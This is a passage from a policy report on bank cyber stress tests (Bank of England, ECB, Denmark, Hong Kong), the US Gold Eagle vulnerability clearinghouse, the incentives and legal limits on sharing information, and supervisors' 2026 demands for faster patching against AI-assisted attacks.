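Baudino distinguishes tests of individual firms, such as the ECB's, from tests of the whole system, such as the Bank of England's. In a test of individual firms, each bank assumes that only it has been attacked and the rest of the industry is working normally. This makes it practical to test a hundred banks at once, but the supervisor learns little about how the banks' responses would affect each other.

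### The Financial Policy Committee's approach

The British tests support the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which is responsible for the stability of the whole British financial system. The Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2024) explains that the committee starts from the services that households and businesses need, such as payments, loans and insurance, and asks what could interrupt them. Well-run firms are essential, but the committee also looks for weaknesses that no firm can remove alone, such as shared software, dependence on a few suppliers or reliance on the same backup resources.

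The committee expects trouble to spread when one firm's outage stops another's work, when missing payments leave banks short of cash (as in the American studies of Fedwire), or when people lose confidence. It considers a loss of confidence the most likely route to a crisis. Banks can process some payments by hand during an outage, but they have no comparable workaround for a loss of confidence.

In March 2021 the FPC set an impact tolerance for payments, the most disruption it would accept. The financial system should be able to make critical payments by the end of the day they are due, even after a severe but plausible disruption. Firms also set tolerances for their own important services, but a firm that considers only its own business may set too long a limit. For example, a payment company might survive a two-day outage even though its users ran short of cash after the first day. A Bank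 of England official quoted in PYMNTS's *BoE Urges UK Payment Firms to Upgrade Operational Resilience* therefore wanted infrastructure firms to involve their users more in setting these limits.

Firms take part in the Bank's stress tests voluntarily, but the Bank has legal powers over some of those firms. After 5.2 million Visa transactions failed in June 2018, the Bank ordered Visa Europe to carry out all the recommendations of an independent review.

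### Altered payments in 2022

*Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test* (Breeden and Mackinnon, 2023) describes the test as an exploratory desktop exercise that no firm could fail. In the scenario, an attacker with help from an insider changed the payee details on retail payments at two firms, so that money would go to the wrong accounts. The firms confirmed the attack outside business hours.

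The timing raised the question of who could make decisions for the industry at night. British firms have agreed a framework for responding to incidents together, but the groups it relies on might be unable to decide quickly enough. Breeden and Mackinnon suggested that firms agree in advance who may act for them. They also wanted banks to check that backup payment systems had enough capacity, and to prepare tools for finding and correcting altered records. Payment systems would probably have to supply much of the clean data. If wages still arrived late, banks could extend overdrafts or provide emergency cash.

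The test also led the FPC to change its standard. In March 2023 the committee accepted that a bank might do more harm by rushing to pay on time than by paying late, and that a bank sometimes cannot recover before a supplier or payment system does. It still expected firms to prepare for such cases and invest in limiting the damage. The change was sensible, because a strict deadline could have encouraged banks to send payments they had good reason to distrust. But it gives a poorly prepared bank an excuse, so supervisors need to ask why a bank could not pay on time.

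The Bank could enforce some of the lessons through its existing rules on operational resilience, the ability to keep critical services running or restore them quickly. Those rules gave firms until March 2025 to show they could stay within their own impact tolerances.

### Unsettled trades in 2024

The 2024 test concerned wholesale markets, in which financial firms trade with each other. Participants considered a suspected cyberattack that cast doubt on the data for settling trades, then a confirmed attack, and finally a longer one. They included large and specialist banks. Representatives of insurers and building societies also took part, as customers of the disrupted services. Participants supplied data and discussed their responses in workshops.

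In *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test*, Mackinnon and Benjamin (2025) judged the firms' recovery capabilities to be mature. However, most participants did not properly understand the FPC's impact tolerance, which was already three years old when the test began. Some decided to process no transactions during the disruption because they feared that processing some would make it harder to reconcile their records later, or that putting urgent payments first would break the rules on treating customers fairly.

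The Financial Conduct Authority, which enforces those rules, replied that a bank would be unlikely to break them by prioritising payments that matter for financial stability. It added that rigidly processing payments in order of arrival was more likely to be a breach. The test had exposed a misunderstanding that could have stopped important payments in a real attack. The regulator could correct it without a new rule or public money.

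Disconnecting from other firms was a harder problem. A bank that cuts its links to a payment system may stop an intruder from spreading, but it also loses any manual method that depends on those links. To reconnect, it needs outside assurance that its systems are safe. Participants acknowledged that getting this assurance could take longer than the FPC's tolerance. Mackinnon and Benjamin suggested that firms look for a reduced level of connection that would let some payments continue.

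The banks could lend to customers whose trades had not settled, but they didn't know enough about those customers' finances to be sure of meeting demand in a long outage.

### Paying when the data may be wrong

Suppose a bank has 50,000 payments worth £10 billion to make today, and an intruder has altered the payee details on 1 percent of them. The bank does not know which ones. If it sends everything and the altered payments are of average size, about £100 million goes to the wrong accounts. A thief would probably choose larger payments, so the loss could be much greater. If the bank sends nothing, the recipients do not get the £10 billion they are due today.

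The bank may have a better option if its payments vary a lot in size. Suppose the largest 1,000 payments add up to £8 billion, and staff can check them against a trusted copy of the payee details before the day ends. The bank can send those payments and hold back the remaining £2 billion until staff have checked the smaller ones too. If it sent the smaller payments unchecked, it would put about £20 million at risk.

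This depends on having a copy that the intruder could not have reached. A bank without one should normally stop, especially if its payments are final. It should also disconnect if staying connected could infect others. A bank that knows which records are affected has a much stronger case for continuing with the rest. Mackinnon and Benjamin list a managed pause as a possible response, but note that a bank may struggle to tell when its pause has begun to threaten financial stability. Supervisors can help by agreeing with banks beforehand which payments need to go first.

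### The ECB's test of 109 banks

The ECB tested almost every bank under its direct supervision between January and July 2024. In its scenario, all preventive measures had failed and an attack had severely damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. *Enhancing banks' resilience against cyber threats* (Tuominen, 2024) explains that the ECB did not test prevention because banks cannot stop every attack.

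All 109 banks had to complete a questionnaire and submit documents for supervisors to examine. They had to show that they could identify the affected services, communicate with customers and suppliers, find temporary ways to operate, and restore data from backups. The ECB also chose 28 banks with different business models and locations for closer testing. Supervisors visited these banks, which had to actually recover their IT systems and prove that the recovery had worked.

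The ECB (2024) concluded that banks had response and recovery plans but needed to improve them. It told banks to work on business continuity, backups and the risks from outside suppliers, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB's cyber security test shows room for improvement for banks* (2024). Each bank received individual feedback, and some fixed faults before the test ended.

The results fed into the ECB's annual assessment of each bank but did not affect its Pillar 2 Guidance, the extra capital that the ECB advises a bank to hold. This was reasonable, because extra capital does not help a bank restore a database. But it also meant that weaknesses carried no direct financial penalty, so banks may have had less reason to spend money on fixing them.

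*Disciplining digital risk* (Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) compares banks that had lagged in cybersecurity with their peers, before and after the ECB announced the test. The lagging banks increased their investment by about 80 percent relative to their peers. The increase was larger at lagging banks under closer supervision, which supports the view that scrutiny caused it. But investment is only an indirect measure of resilience, and the study does not establish that these banks could restore their systems faster.

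### New tests in 2025 and 2026

The Danish Financial Supervisory Authority's *Cyberstresstest* (2024) describes a test, inspired by the Bank of England, of four banks and three data centres that are critical to Danish finance. In the scenario, customers first saw wrong amounts entering and leaving their accounts. An attack on a technology supplier then disabled key services for at least a week, and the banks could not assume they could restore the systems themselves. In a second test, the authority worked with Denmark's central bank to examine how firms would cooperate, and had them make some decisions live. It planned to publish a report in 2026.

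In April 2026 the Bank of England began a test of disruption at a cloud provider and other suppliers. The Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* says the Bank will invite all systemically important firms to take part in turn, and bring in unregulated companies as observers and advisers. This would let the Bank involve software makers and AI companies.

The Bank expects to publish the findings in summer 2027, by which time criminals may have an open-weight model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra. Participants will learn during the test, but other banks would benefit from receiving the most urgent lessons early.

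The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the territory's banks, announced a broader programme on 2 June 2026. HKMA's *Strengthening Cyber Resilience amid Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Cyber Threats* (2026) told banks to review whether their defences would still work against faster attacks. The HKMA also set up a task force on AI-driven cyber risks. With the banking industry, it was developing a Cyber Resilience Testing Framework to test how banks respond to and recover from a breach, and it aimed to try the framework with selected banks in late 2026. HKMA's *Priorities for 2026 and Beyond* had already included the framework and a pilot, so frontier AI was probably not the only reason for them.

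Hong Kong's authorities had also prepared a map of cyber risks that shows where financial firms depend on each other or on the same suppliers, and they completed its first full run in March 2026 (HKMA, 2026). The map could help them choose a supplier whose failure would affect many banks, and then test those banks together.

### Attacks on live systems

A stress test starts after the attacker has got in, so supervisors need another way to find out how easily that could happen. In Britain's CBEST programme, which reached its tenth anniversary in 2024 (Bank of England, 2024), testers use intelligence about real threats to stage controlled attacks on firms' live systems. TIBER-EU is the European framework for the same kind of test.

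These tests can reveal faults that a bank would not report in a questionnaire because it doesn't know about them. In British tests, banks have struggled with basic security, according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*. But testers cannot responsibly shut down several banks to see what happens to payments. Testers may show that an intruder could reach a bank's ledger, while a stress test examines what would happen if the intruder corrupted it.

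The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires selected firms to undergo an attack of this kind at least every three years, as McCaul (2024) noted in slides for the ECB. At the rate the AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete would grow about 200-fold in that time. Supervisors could ask for smaller tests between these attacks, using the latest models against a bank's most important systems.

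In sector-wide exercises, many firms and authorities practise communicating and making decisions together. The G7 countries' authorities regularly rehearse their response to an incident that crosses borders. Such an exercise can reveal that two regulators would give banks conflicting instructions, which a live attack on one bank or a written questionnaire is unlikely to reveal. But an exercise among officials won't show whether a particular bank's backup works.

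### A test for the age of AI

The ESRB's July 2026 report included three hypothetical narratives, but the ESRB did not estimate how likely they are. In the mildest, criminals use AI to attack smaller banks and crypto companies, and worried customers move their deposits to larger banks. In the next, intelligence agencies hide in the systems of big banks and financial authorities, and the banks dismiss the signs as system noise. In the worst, a state attacks payment and settlement systems, spreads false information and leaks its AI model so that criminals join in.

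None of the narratives centres on a flaw in common software or a patch that causes an outage, though the ESRB discusses both dangers elsewhere in the report. A supervisor could combine the two in one test, for example one in which 40 banks use the same file-transfer program and its maker discovers a serious flaw.

| Time | What happens | What banks have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Friday evening | The maker releases an urgent patch | Whether to install it immediately or test it first |
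| Saturday morning | Attackers use AI to turn the patch into an exploit and break into eight banks | Whether to switch the program off |
| Sunday | Two of the eight find altered payment records; the other six are unsure | Whether to trust their own data |
| Monday morning | The patch crashes payment software at five other banks | Whether to remove it and expose the flaw again |
| Monday afternoon | False reports of lost savings spread, and healthy banks start to disconnect | Which payments to keep sending, and to whom |
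| Tuesday | All eight banks seek outside assurance so that they can reconnect | Which bank the specialists should examine first |

In 2025, criminals took an average of 29 minutes to move from their first point of entry to other systems in a network, according to CrowdStrike figures that Crisanto and colleagues cite. A bank that needs an hour to assemble its decision-makers on a Saturday would often be too late to contain the intruder. The bank could let software disconnect systems automatically, but a false alarm might then stop its payments.

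Restoring a backup would not be enough either, because the restored system would contain the same flawed program. The bank would have to fix or isolate the program before reconnecting. If the intruder had been inside for three months, as in the ESRB's espionage narrative, recent backups might also contain the intruder's backdoor.

The banks would then compete for specialist teams. If four teams were available and each needed five days to examine a bank, four of the eight banks would wait ten days for clearance, far longer than the FPC's tolerance allows. A supervisor who assessed each bank's plan separately might find nothing wrong with any of them.

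The earlier tests would miss much of this. The ECB told each bank to assume the rest of the industry was unaffected, so all 109 could have planned to rely on the same specialists. The Bank of England's 2022 scenario included simultaneous attacks on two firms, but not a flaw they shared with dozens of others. Its 2024 test examined effects on customers, but the disruption began with settlement data, not with software used throughout the banking system. The Danish test came closest, because its banks had to wait for a supplier to recover. None of the published scenarios includes a patch that makes the outage worse.

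A realistic version would need the software's maker to say how soon it could produce a second patch, and the central bank to make its own decisions about emergency loans and longer opening hours. Baudino argues that a complete test should include the authorities' plans for communicating with the public, since one bank cannot settle doubts about the whole system with its own assurances.

### Criticisms and replies

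One criticism is that officials invent the scenarios and may choose an attack that banks already know how to handle. Breeden and Mackinnon said that the 2022 scenario did not draw on threat intelligence, and participants could adapt it to their own business if they kept it severe. Firms know their systems best, so their advice can make a test more realistic, but they can also steer the test away from their weak points. Officials can reduce this risk by changing the scenario partway through. Mackinnon and Benjamin suggest, for example, making the outage longer, timing it close to the end of trading or assuming that the first backup has failed.

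A cyber stress test can be useful even if nothing exactly like its scenario has happened. A bank can learn from it that it has no clean copy of its payee records, which would matter in many real attacks. But supervisors should be cautious about concluding that a bank is safe because it coped with one hypothetical scenario.

A more serious criticism is that the tests rely on banks' own answers. Baudino warns that banks may underestimate the damage and may tend to report by default that they would meet their recovery targets. Supervisors can check documents, question banks in workshops and compare similar firms. If most banks expect to take three days to recover and one promises four hours, supervisors can ask that bank to prove it. Comparison won't help if all the banks make the same mistake, such as each assuming that a supplier will answer its call first.

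Actual recovery tests are better evidence than banks' answers, but 81 of the 109 banks in the ECB's test did not have to perform one. Authorities can also do some of the modelling themselves, as researchers did with Fedwire payments. An article in the ECB's *Macroprudential Bulletin* presents such modelling as a complement to tests that rely on banks' answers. The modelling could show which banks would run short of cash, but not whether their backups work.

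The tests also attach no probabilities to their scenarios, which makes it hard to decide how much protection is worth buying. Severe cyberattacks are too rare for a reliable estimate, and AI is changing how likely they are. But supervisors can often work backwards from the cost. If a backup payment system costs £20 million a year and would prevent £1 billion of damage in a severe attack, it is worth having if such attacks are expected more than once every 50 years. Officials may be able to agree on whether attacks are likely to be more frequent than that without agreeing on a precise figure. Some improvements, such as deciding who can act at night, are so cheap that the probability hardly matters.

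The ECB did not publish how many of the 28 banks recovered on time, so outsiders cannot tell whether "room for improvement" meant minor faults or widespread failure. The risk of helping attackers justifies keeping weak banks' names secret, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold combined figures, especially after banks have fixed the faults. The ECB could publish the range of recovery times and the number of banks that missed their own targets.

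The Bank of England has been more open about methods and lessons. In July 2025 it published the findings of its 2024 test, along with planning materials for other firms, and allowed participants to discuss their experience with customers and foreign regulators. This was more than a year after the test was due to start, and banks that share a supplier with a participant would have benefited from a private warning much sooner.

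## Gold Eagle and the sharing of information about vulnerabilities

A bank can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about, and often someone else, such as a researcher, an AI company or a rival bank, finds it first. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told the Treasury to create a vulnerability clearinghouse, a body that collects, checks and prioritises reports of flaws and is unrelated to the clearing houses that settle trades. The government launched it on 14 July as Gold Eagle. Participation is voluntary, so its value depends on whether companies will tell a government department about weaknesses they would rather keep quiet.

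### How Gold Eagle works

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directed the clearinghouse to coordinate scanning so that organisations don't all search the same code, confirm that reported flaws are real, and help prioritise repairs and distribute patches. The Treasury leads the work with the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Pentagon, whose National Security Agency (NSA) helped set up the clearinghouse.

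Suppose a security company uses an AI model to search a popular file-transfer program and finds a serious flaw. It reports the flaw to Gold Eagle, which checks that the flaw is real and that nobody has already reported it. Engineers from government and industry then decide which flaws to fix first, according to an official quoted in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. A report that qualifies becomes a case in VINCE, an older platform where finders, software makers and coordinators can discuss a flaw before it becomes public. The maker writes a patch, and Gold Eagle is supposed to get it quickly to software vendors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, including banks.

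Press coverage in July described VINCE as the place to submit vulnerability reports. In August CISA said that Gold Eagle is an additional channel for large volumes of AI-assisted reports and that VINCE remains its main tool for disclosure (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). The later stages are therefore less experimental than the launch suggested. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) notes that a centre at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated the disclosure of flaws since 1988 and has run VINCE since 2020. The centre and CISA already share a method that sorts flaws by urgency without scoring them numerically.

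Gold Eagle is voluntary at every stage, so the finder does not have to report a flaw, the software maker does not have to write a patch, and a bank does not have to install it. By contrast, CISA's June directive gave civilian federal agencies as little as three days to patch the most dangerous flaws. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) notes that the launch announcement did not explain what commitments, if any, software makers or infrastructure owners would make. Gold Eagle may therefore speed up warnings about newly discovered flaws, but it can do little to speed up the repairs that follow, where the worst delays already are.

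By December 2026, there was little public evidence of Gold Eagle's results. At the launch, the White House (2026) said the programme was already receiving and ranking flaws, but gave no figures. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, but accepted that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. The Treasury could resolve some of this uncertainty, without helping attackers, by publishing the typical time from report to patch and the share of reports that turned out to be duplicates.

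Removing duplicate reports would be useful even if Gold Eagle did nothing else, because volunteer maintainers of open source code have struggled with large numbers of AI-generated reports. But Cybersecurity Dive reported on two similar private programmes. The Linux Foundation runs one, Akrites, with support from Anthropic and Microsoft. The security vendor Chainguard launched the other, Athena, with partners that include JPMorgan Chase. If the three do not compare their lists, a maintainer could get the same report from each.

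### Four kinds of information

A bank may gain from sharing some kinds of information and lose from sharing others, though people often talk about "information sharing" as a single activity.

| What a firm shares | Who gains most | Who may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of an attack | Banks the attacker has not reached yet | The sender, if customers learn of the attack |
| Unpatched flaws | The software's maker, and its users once a patch exists | Every user, if the report leaks |
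| Fixes and lessons | Small banks with few specialists | Large banks that paid to work them out |
| Incident reports | Authorities, and the firms they warn | The reporting firm, which may face penalties or lawsuits |

Signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious website or a new technique, are the easiest information to share. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) describes a federal system that passes them automatically between computers. They lose value quickly because attackers can change addresses, so a bank gains little by keeping them to itself.

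An unpatched flaw can stay useful to an attacker for months, so sharing it makes everyone who uses the software depend on the discretion of everyone who hears about it. Fixes and lessons are safer to share, although a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. If a large bank finds that a patch crashes its payment software, for example, it could spare hundreds of others the same outage by telling them that afternoon.

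Incident reports are different because the law often requires them. Since 2022 American banks have had to notify their main federal regulator of serious computer incidents within 36 hours. A 2022 law also requires companies in critical industries to report incidents to CISA. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline for the detailed rule, which has been under White House review since 1 October 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Gold Eagle does not replace these reports, so a bank that tells Gold Eagle about a flaw still has to tell its regulator if an attacker has used that flaw to cause a serious incident.

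### Why firms hold back

Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, showed that sharing information can let firms reach the same level of security for less money. But each firm does better still if it uses what the others share and contributes nothing. If every firm does this, no information is shared and the savings disappear. An agreement to share therefore needs to reward firms that contribute or penalize those that don't.

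*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose, 2005) models two firms that compete on price and may lose customers if shared information leaks. In the model, a firm that shares more has reason to spend more on security technology, and vice versa. Sharing is worth more to large firms and in industries where customers can easily switch. Fierce competitors have more to fear from each other, but in the model better security also softens price competition.

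Whether sharing encourages banks to invest in security or to free ride depends largely on what they share. A list of malicious addresses is useful only to a bank that monitors its network, so sharing it makes monitoring more worthwhile, as in Gal-Or and Ghose's model. A report of a flaw saves other banks from searching for it, which encourages them to free ride on others' searches, as Gordon and colleagues' argument would predict. Supervisors can therefore largely leave banks to exchange warning signs, but may have to pay for searches for flaws or require banks to contribute to them.

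Neither model quantifies the fear of embarrassment or legal trouble. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former federal security official, said that companies may hesitate to report a flaw to the government, especially before a fix exists, because they know little about how the government would protect them. Barney referred to SolarWinds, whose software hackers used to reach many of its customers in 2020. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds and its security chief in 2023, quoting employees' messages to each other about weak security. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 and the agency dropped the rest in 2025, but a company's lawyer could still conclude that writing less down is safer.

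### How banks already share

Banks share warnings mainly through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), which the industry set up in 1999 after a presidential directive encouraged each critical industry to create such a body. It addresses two of the reasons firms stay silent. Members can submit warnings anonymously, so a bank can warn its competitors without admitting an attack, and their fees spread some of the cost of analysis. Members also label each item to show how far others may pass it on.

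FS-ISAC works best for sharing signs of attacks and practical advice. Its members are mostly users of software, so they can warn each other about a flaw but usually can't repair it. Sheltered Harbor, the scheme in which banks keep protected copies of customer accounts, began after industry and government exercises in 2015 showed the need for it. Banks turned that shared lesson into a common standard, which is harder than circulating a report but much more useful when a ledger fails.

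In Britain, the Bank of England and the trade association UK Finance have jointly chaired the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, in which firms and authorities write response plans and guidance together. The guidance is voluntary and does not count as a supervisory expectation. This probably makes the discussion franker, because a bank can admit a problem without helping to create a rule it would have to follow. However, the weakest firms may be the ones that ignore the guidance.

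The newest body, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, includes companies outside finance. JPMorgan Chase helped to establish it with Mastercard and Berkshire Hathaway Energy, and in July 2026 Jamie Dimon began calling other chief executives to recruit them. More than 40 companies in banking, energy, telecommunications, transport and other utilities had joined by early August, according to unnamed sources cited by Reuters and reported in *Jamie Dimon leads new industry push to manage AI risks across banking* (Almazora, 2026). Members are to compare how they use AI, what risks it brings and what safeguards they need, and to discuss these with federal regulators.

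Banks depend on electricity and telephone companies as much as on other banks, but bank supervisors do not oversee those companies, so the Alliance could fill a gap. There is no public sign yet, however, that its members have promised to report flaws or repair them by a certain date. The Alliance is also likely to reach large companies first, because it grows through calls from the head of the largest American bank.

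### Legal obstacles

A bank that warns others about a supplier's product may break a confidentiality clause in its contract. The supplier may sue if the warning is wrong, and even a correct warning may be used by the bank's customers as evidence that the bank knew of a danger and did too little. The main American protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It shields companies from lawsuits when they share threat information in the approved way, exempts that information from public disclosure laws, and preserves legal privilege. Companies must first remove personal details that are not needed to describe the threat.

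The Act's definition of threat information includes security vulnerabilities, so its protection can cover much of what Gold Eagle handles. That protection is not automatic, and K&L Gates warned companies not to assume that a report sent through a university's platform counts as sharing with the federal government. Independent researchers have less protection. Under a 2022 Justice Department policy, federal prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but the policy does not prevent private lawsuits or state prosecutions, and a future administration could withdraw it.

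Companies worry about competition law because authorities may suspect rivals who meet in private of fixing prices. American competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to cause problems, and the 2015 Act added an explicit exemption, which does not cover boycotts. Ten banks may therefore tell each other about a flaw in a vendor's program, but they would take a legal risk by agreeing to stop buying from that vendor until it wrote a patch. Each bank can still decide separately to stop buying, and a supervisor can press all of them to reconsider the product.

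Supervised firms face an additional obstacle because of confidentiality rules. In the United States, an examiner's findings are confidential supervisory information that belongs to the agency, and a bank generally may not show them to other banks without permission. If an examiner discovers that a common backup product fails under load, the bank can share its own test results but not the examiner's report. There is good reason for the rule, since a leaked report could start a run. But it also means that examiners, who see many banks, are often the only people able to notice that several have the same weakness. They could issue a warning that names the product without identifying any bank.

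The 2015 Act has become unreliable. It lapsed for six weeks in the autumn of 2025 and for three days in early 2026. A stopgap funding bill in September moved the Act's expiry to 11 December 2026 (Defense One, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). The House version of the annual defence bill would renew it for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a long renewal unless it also stops officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). On 1 November, 35 business groups asked Congress for the ten-year version, arguing that AI had shortened the time between finding a flaw and using it (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026).

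It is not clear how much damage another lapse of the Act would do. A White House official told reporters in July that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. But the security chief of the health industry's sharing centre told Infosecurity Magazine (*CISA 2015 Receives Extension, Offering Brief Relief for Cyber Information Sharing*) that the 2025 lapse had almost no effect on the rate of sharing. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a sharing group for companies, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" either, though the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers.

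These are two people's impressions of short lapses that many expected Congress to repair, so they are weak evidence about a permanent expiry, but they suggest that companies with established relationships will keep sharing information. Gold Eagle is more vulnerable to expiry than FS-ISAC because it is new and needs people who have never shared information with the government before.

### Whom to tell, and when

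Anyone who holds a report of an unpatched flaw has to decide how many people to warn. A warned bank may be able to switch off the vulnerable feature until the patch arrives, but each additional recipient could leak the report.

Suppose 1,000 banks use a program with a flaw, and the patch is two weeks away. There is a 10 percent chance that attackers will find the flaw on their own before then. Each bank that is warned can protect itself, but has a 1 percent chance of leaking the information. If attackers learn of the flaw, they can reach every bank that was not warned.

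| Banks warned | Chance that attackers learn of the flaw | Banks not warned | Expected number exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10 | 19% | 990 | 184 |
| 40 | 40% | 960 | 382 |
| 200 | 88% | 800 | 704 |
| 900 | over 99% | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 0 | 0 |

A leak harms the banks that were not warned, so warning some banks is worse than warning none unless the warning reaches about 900 of the 1,000. Warning all of them is the best option in the example only because it assumes that every bank can protect itself without a patch. If a third could not, warning all 1,000 would leave about 333 exposed, more than three times as many as silence would. This is an argument for telling very few people until a remedy exists and then telling everyone at once.

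A clearinghouse should choose early recipients by how many others they can protect. If the ten recipients were cloud companies and software vendors that together could protect 600 of the banks, the expected number of banks exposed would fall to about 74. A large bank that can protect only itself has a weaker claim to an early warning, however important it is. Anthropic applied a similar principle when it expanded Project Glasswing.

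Once attackers know about the flaw, secrecy no longer serves its purpose and leaves all 1,000 banks exposed. In September 2026 the software maker Citrix patched flaws in its NetScaler product that attackers were already using. The patch came only after a weekend of unofficial warnings, and Citrix's own warning came too late for some customers (Kapko (2026), in *Citrix patches actively exploited NetScaler zero-days after a weekend of unofficial warnings*). Someone who finds a flaw can also end the secrecy deliberately. In November a researcher in a dispute with N-able, which makes software for managing computers remotely, published demonstrations of attacks on the company's product. N-able briefly disabled access to its platform and issued an urgent fix (Jones (2026), in *N-able issues hotfix after researcher dumps PoCs in disclosure spat*).

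Some software has too many users for any coordinator to warn them all privately, and many of them do not know they use it. After hackers attacked Log4j, an open source logging tool, in 2021, CISA and private companies needed months to find and fix the affected programs, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

If researchers find a critical flaw in a component as common as Log4j, the practical choice is between telling a handful of people and telling everyone, so it is sensible to keep the flaw secret at first. But the secret may get out before a patch is ready, and a coordinator should prepare for that. When Gold Eagle accepts a serious report, its staff could immediately draft a public notice with a temporary defence and keep it ready in case of a leak. Banks would need such a notice more than most organisations, because a bank that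 restricts access for an evening may stop wages and rent from arriving.

Gold Eagle's records are also a target, since a thief who copied them would have a list of unpatched flaws. In July officials were still working out how to distribute findings without leaks. The NSA's involvement adds to the worry because the agency also breaks into foreign computers and can use unpatched flaws to do it. The 2017 WannaCry attack used an exploit leaked from the NSA. Companies would have more reason to trust Gold Eagle if the government publicly promised to send every confirmed flaw to the software's maker, without exceptions for intelligence work.

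### Speaking to an authority that can punish

Banks already tell their supervisors a lot, partly because examiners can demand it. Federal law also lets a bank give its regulator privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else. But an examiner has to know what to ask. A bank will answer if asked how many of its servers run a particular software version, but it may never mention an unexpected weakness that only it has noticed.

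Suppose a bank discovers that it left a serious flaw in a payment system open for 60 days. Other banks with the same product would benefit from knowing why. The bank expects to face $10 million in fines and extra work if examiners find the fault, and it puts the chance of that at 30 percent, so silence has an expected cost of $3 million. A bank that considers only this will report the fault only if reporting costs less than $3 million, so the discount for reporting must exceed 70 percent. If concealment carried an additional $10 million penalty, the expected cost of silence would be $6 million and a discount of just over 40 percent would be enough.

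The calculation leaves out the long-term value to a bank of keeping its examiners' trust, and most banks are probably more forthcoming than it implies. Still, the calculation helps to explain why firms asked the Treasury in April not to punish those that report promptly. A small or vague discount will have little effect on a bank that thinks examiners are unlikely to find the fault.

Another solution is to have people report to a body that cannot punish them. American aviation has done this since 1976. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before it publishes the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's licence, does not use these reports as evidence except in cases of accidents or crimes. It can still act on a mistake it discovers independently, even if the pilot has reported it.

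Gold Eagle only partly achieves this separation. A university centre runs VINCE and has no power over banks, but the Treasury leads the programme, and the OCC, one of the main bank supervisors, is an independent bureau of the Treasury. The 2015 Act restricts regulators' use of shared information for enforcement, as the law firm Wiley explains in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), but that safeguard would not cover new reports if the Act expired. PYMNTS's *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ AI Cybersecurity Initiative* raised the possibility that the programme would eventually influence how regulators judge banks' management of cyber risk. A bank might then worry that examiners would time its response to each warning and later ask why it had taken three weeks.

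A supervisor could reasonably ask how a bank responded to the warnings it received. Without asking, the supervisor would have no way of knowing whether the warnings did any good. It would be better to protect the information a bank volunteers to the clearinghouse, but let examiners check how the bank responds to warnings that every bank receives.

The drawback of separation is that the supervisor may learn late that a particular bank is in danger. The clearinghouse would need an exception for immediate threats to payments, and banks would have to know in advance what the exception covered. In other cases, supervisors rarely need to know which bank reported a flaw. If they know which product is affected, they can ask every bank whether it uses that product, and the bank that made the report will answer along with the rest.

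## Supervisors' instructions to banks in 2026

In 2026, supervisors in many countries told banks to repair known flaws faster. Most offered advice and left each bank to decide how to follow it. The ECB also demanded a written plan from every bank it supervises directly.

### The ECB's letter

On 7 July the ECB wrote to the chief executives of these roughly 110 banks. Claudia Buch, who chairs its supervisory board, signed the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026). She described faster attacks as a long-term change rather than a danger from one model. Each bank had to assess the threat and send its supervisors an action plan by 31 October, setting out what it would do, who would do it, by when and with what resources.

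The most urgent work was on systems that outsiders can reach over the internet. Buch suggested that banks identify these systems and any open source components in them, and repair them before cloud and internal systems. Banks should also prepare to install more patches more often, employ enough people to do it, and require faster repairs in their contracts with suppliers. In the longer term, they should replace outdated systems and divide their networks so that an intruder who breaks into one part cannot easily reach the others. They should assume that some attackers will get through, and practise for attacks that use a zero-day or disable a cloud provider.

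The ECB also told banks to fix the faults it had already found without delay, including those from its 2024 stress test. This suggests some banks had left known weaknesses open for about two years.

The letter sets no time limit for installing a patch, and it asks banks only to consider the detailed measures. A bank could promise to patch faster without saying how long it takes now. The ECB could ask for a monthly figure as simple as the credit derivatives dealers' count of old trades, such as the number of critical flaws open for more than a week on internet-facing systems.

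Banks had almost 17 weeks to write their plans, and attackers' tools improved in the meantime. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, after the deadline, so any estimates in the plans of what attackers could do were probably too low within weeks. Most of a good plan would still be useful, because dividing a network or replacing an unsupported server helps against any model.

### Comparing the plans

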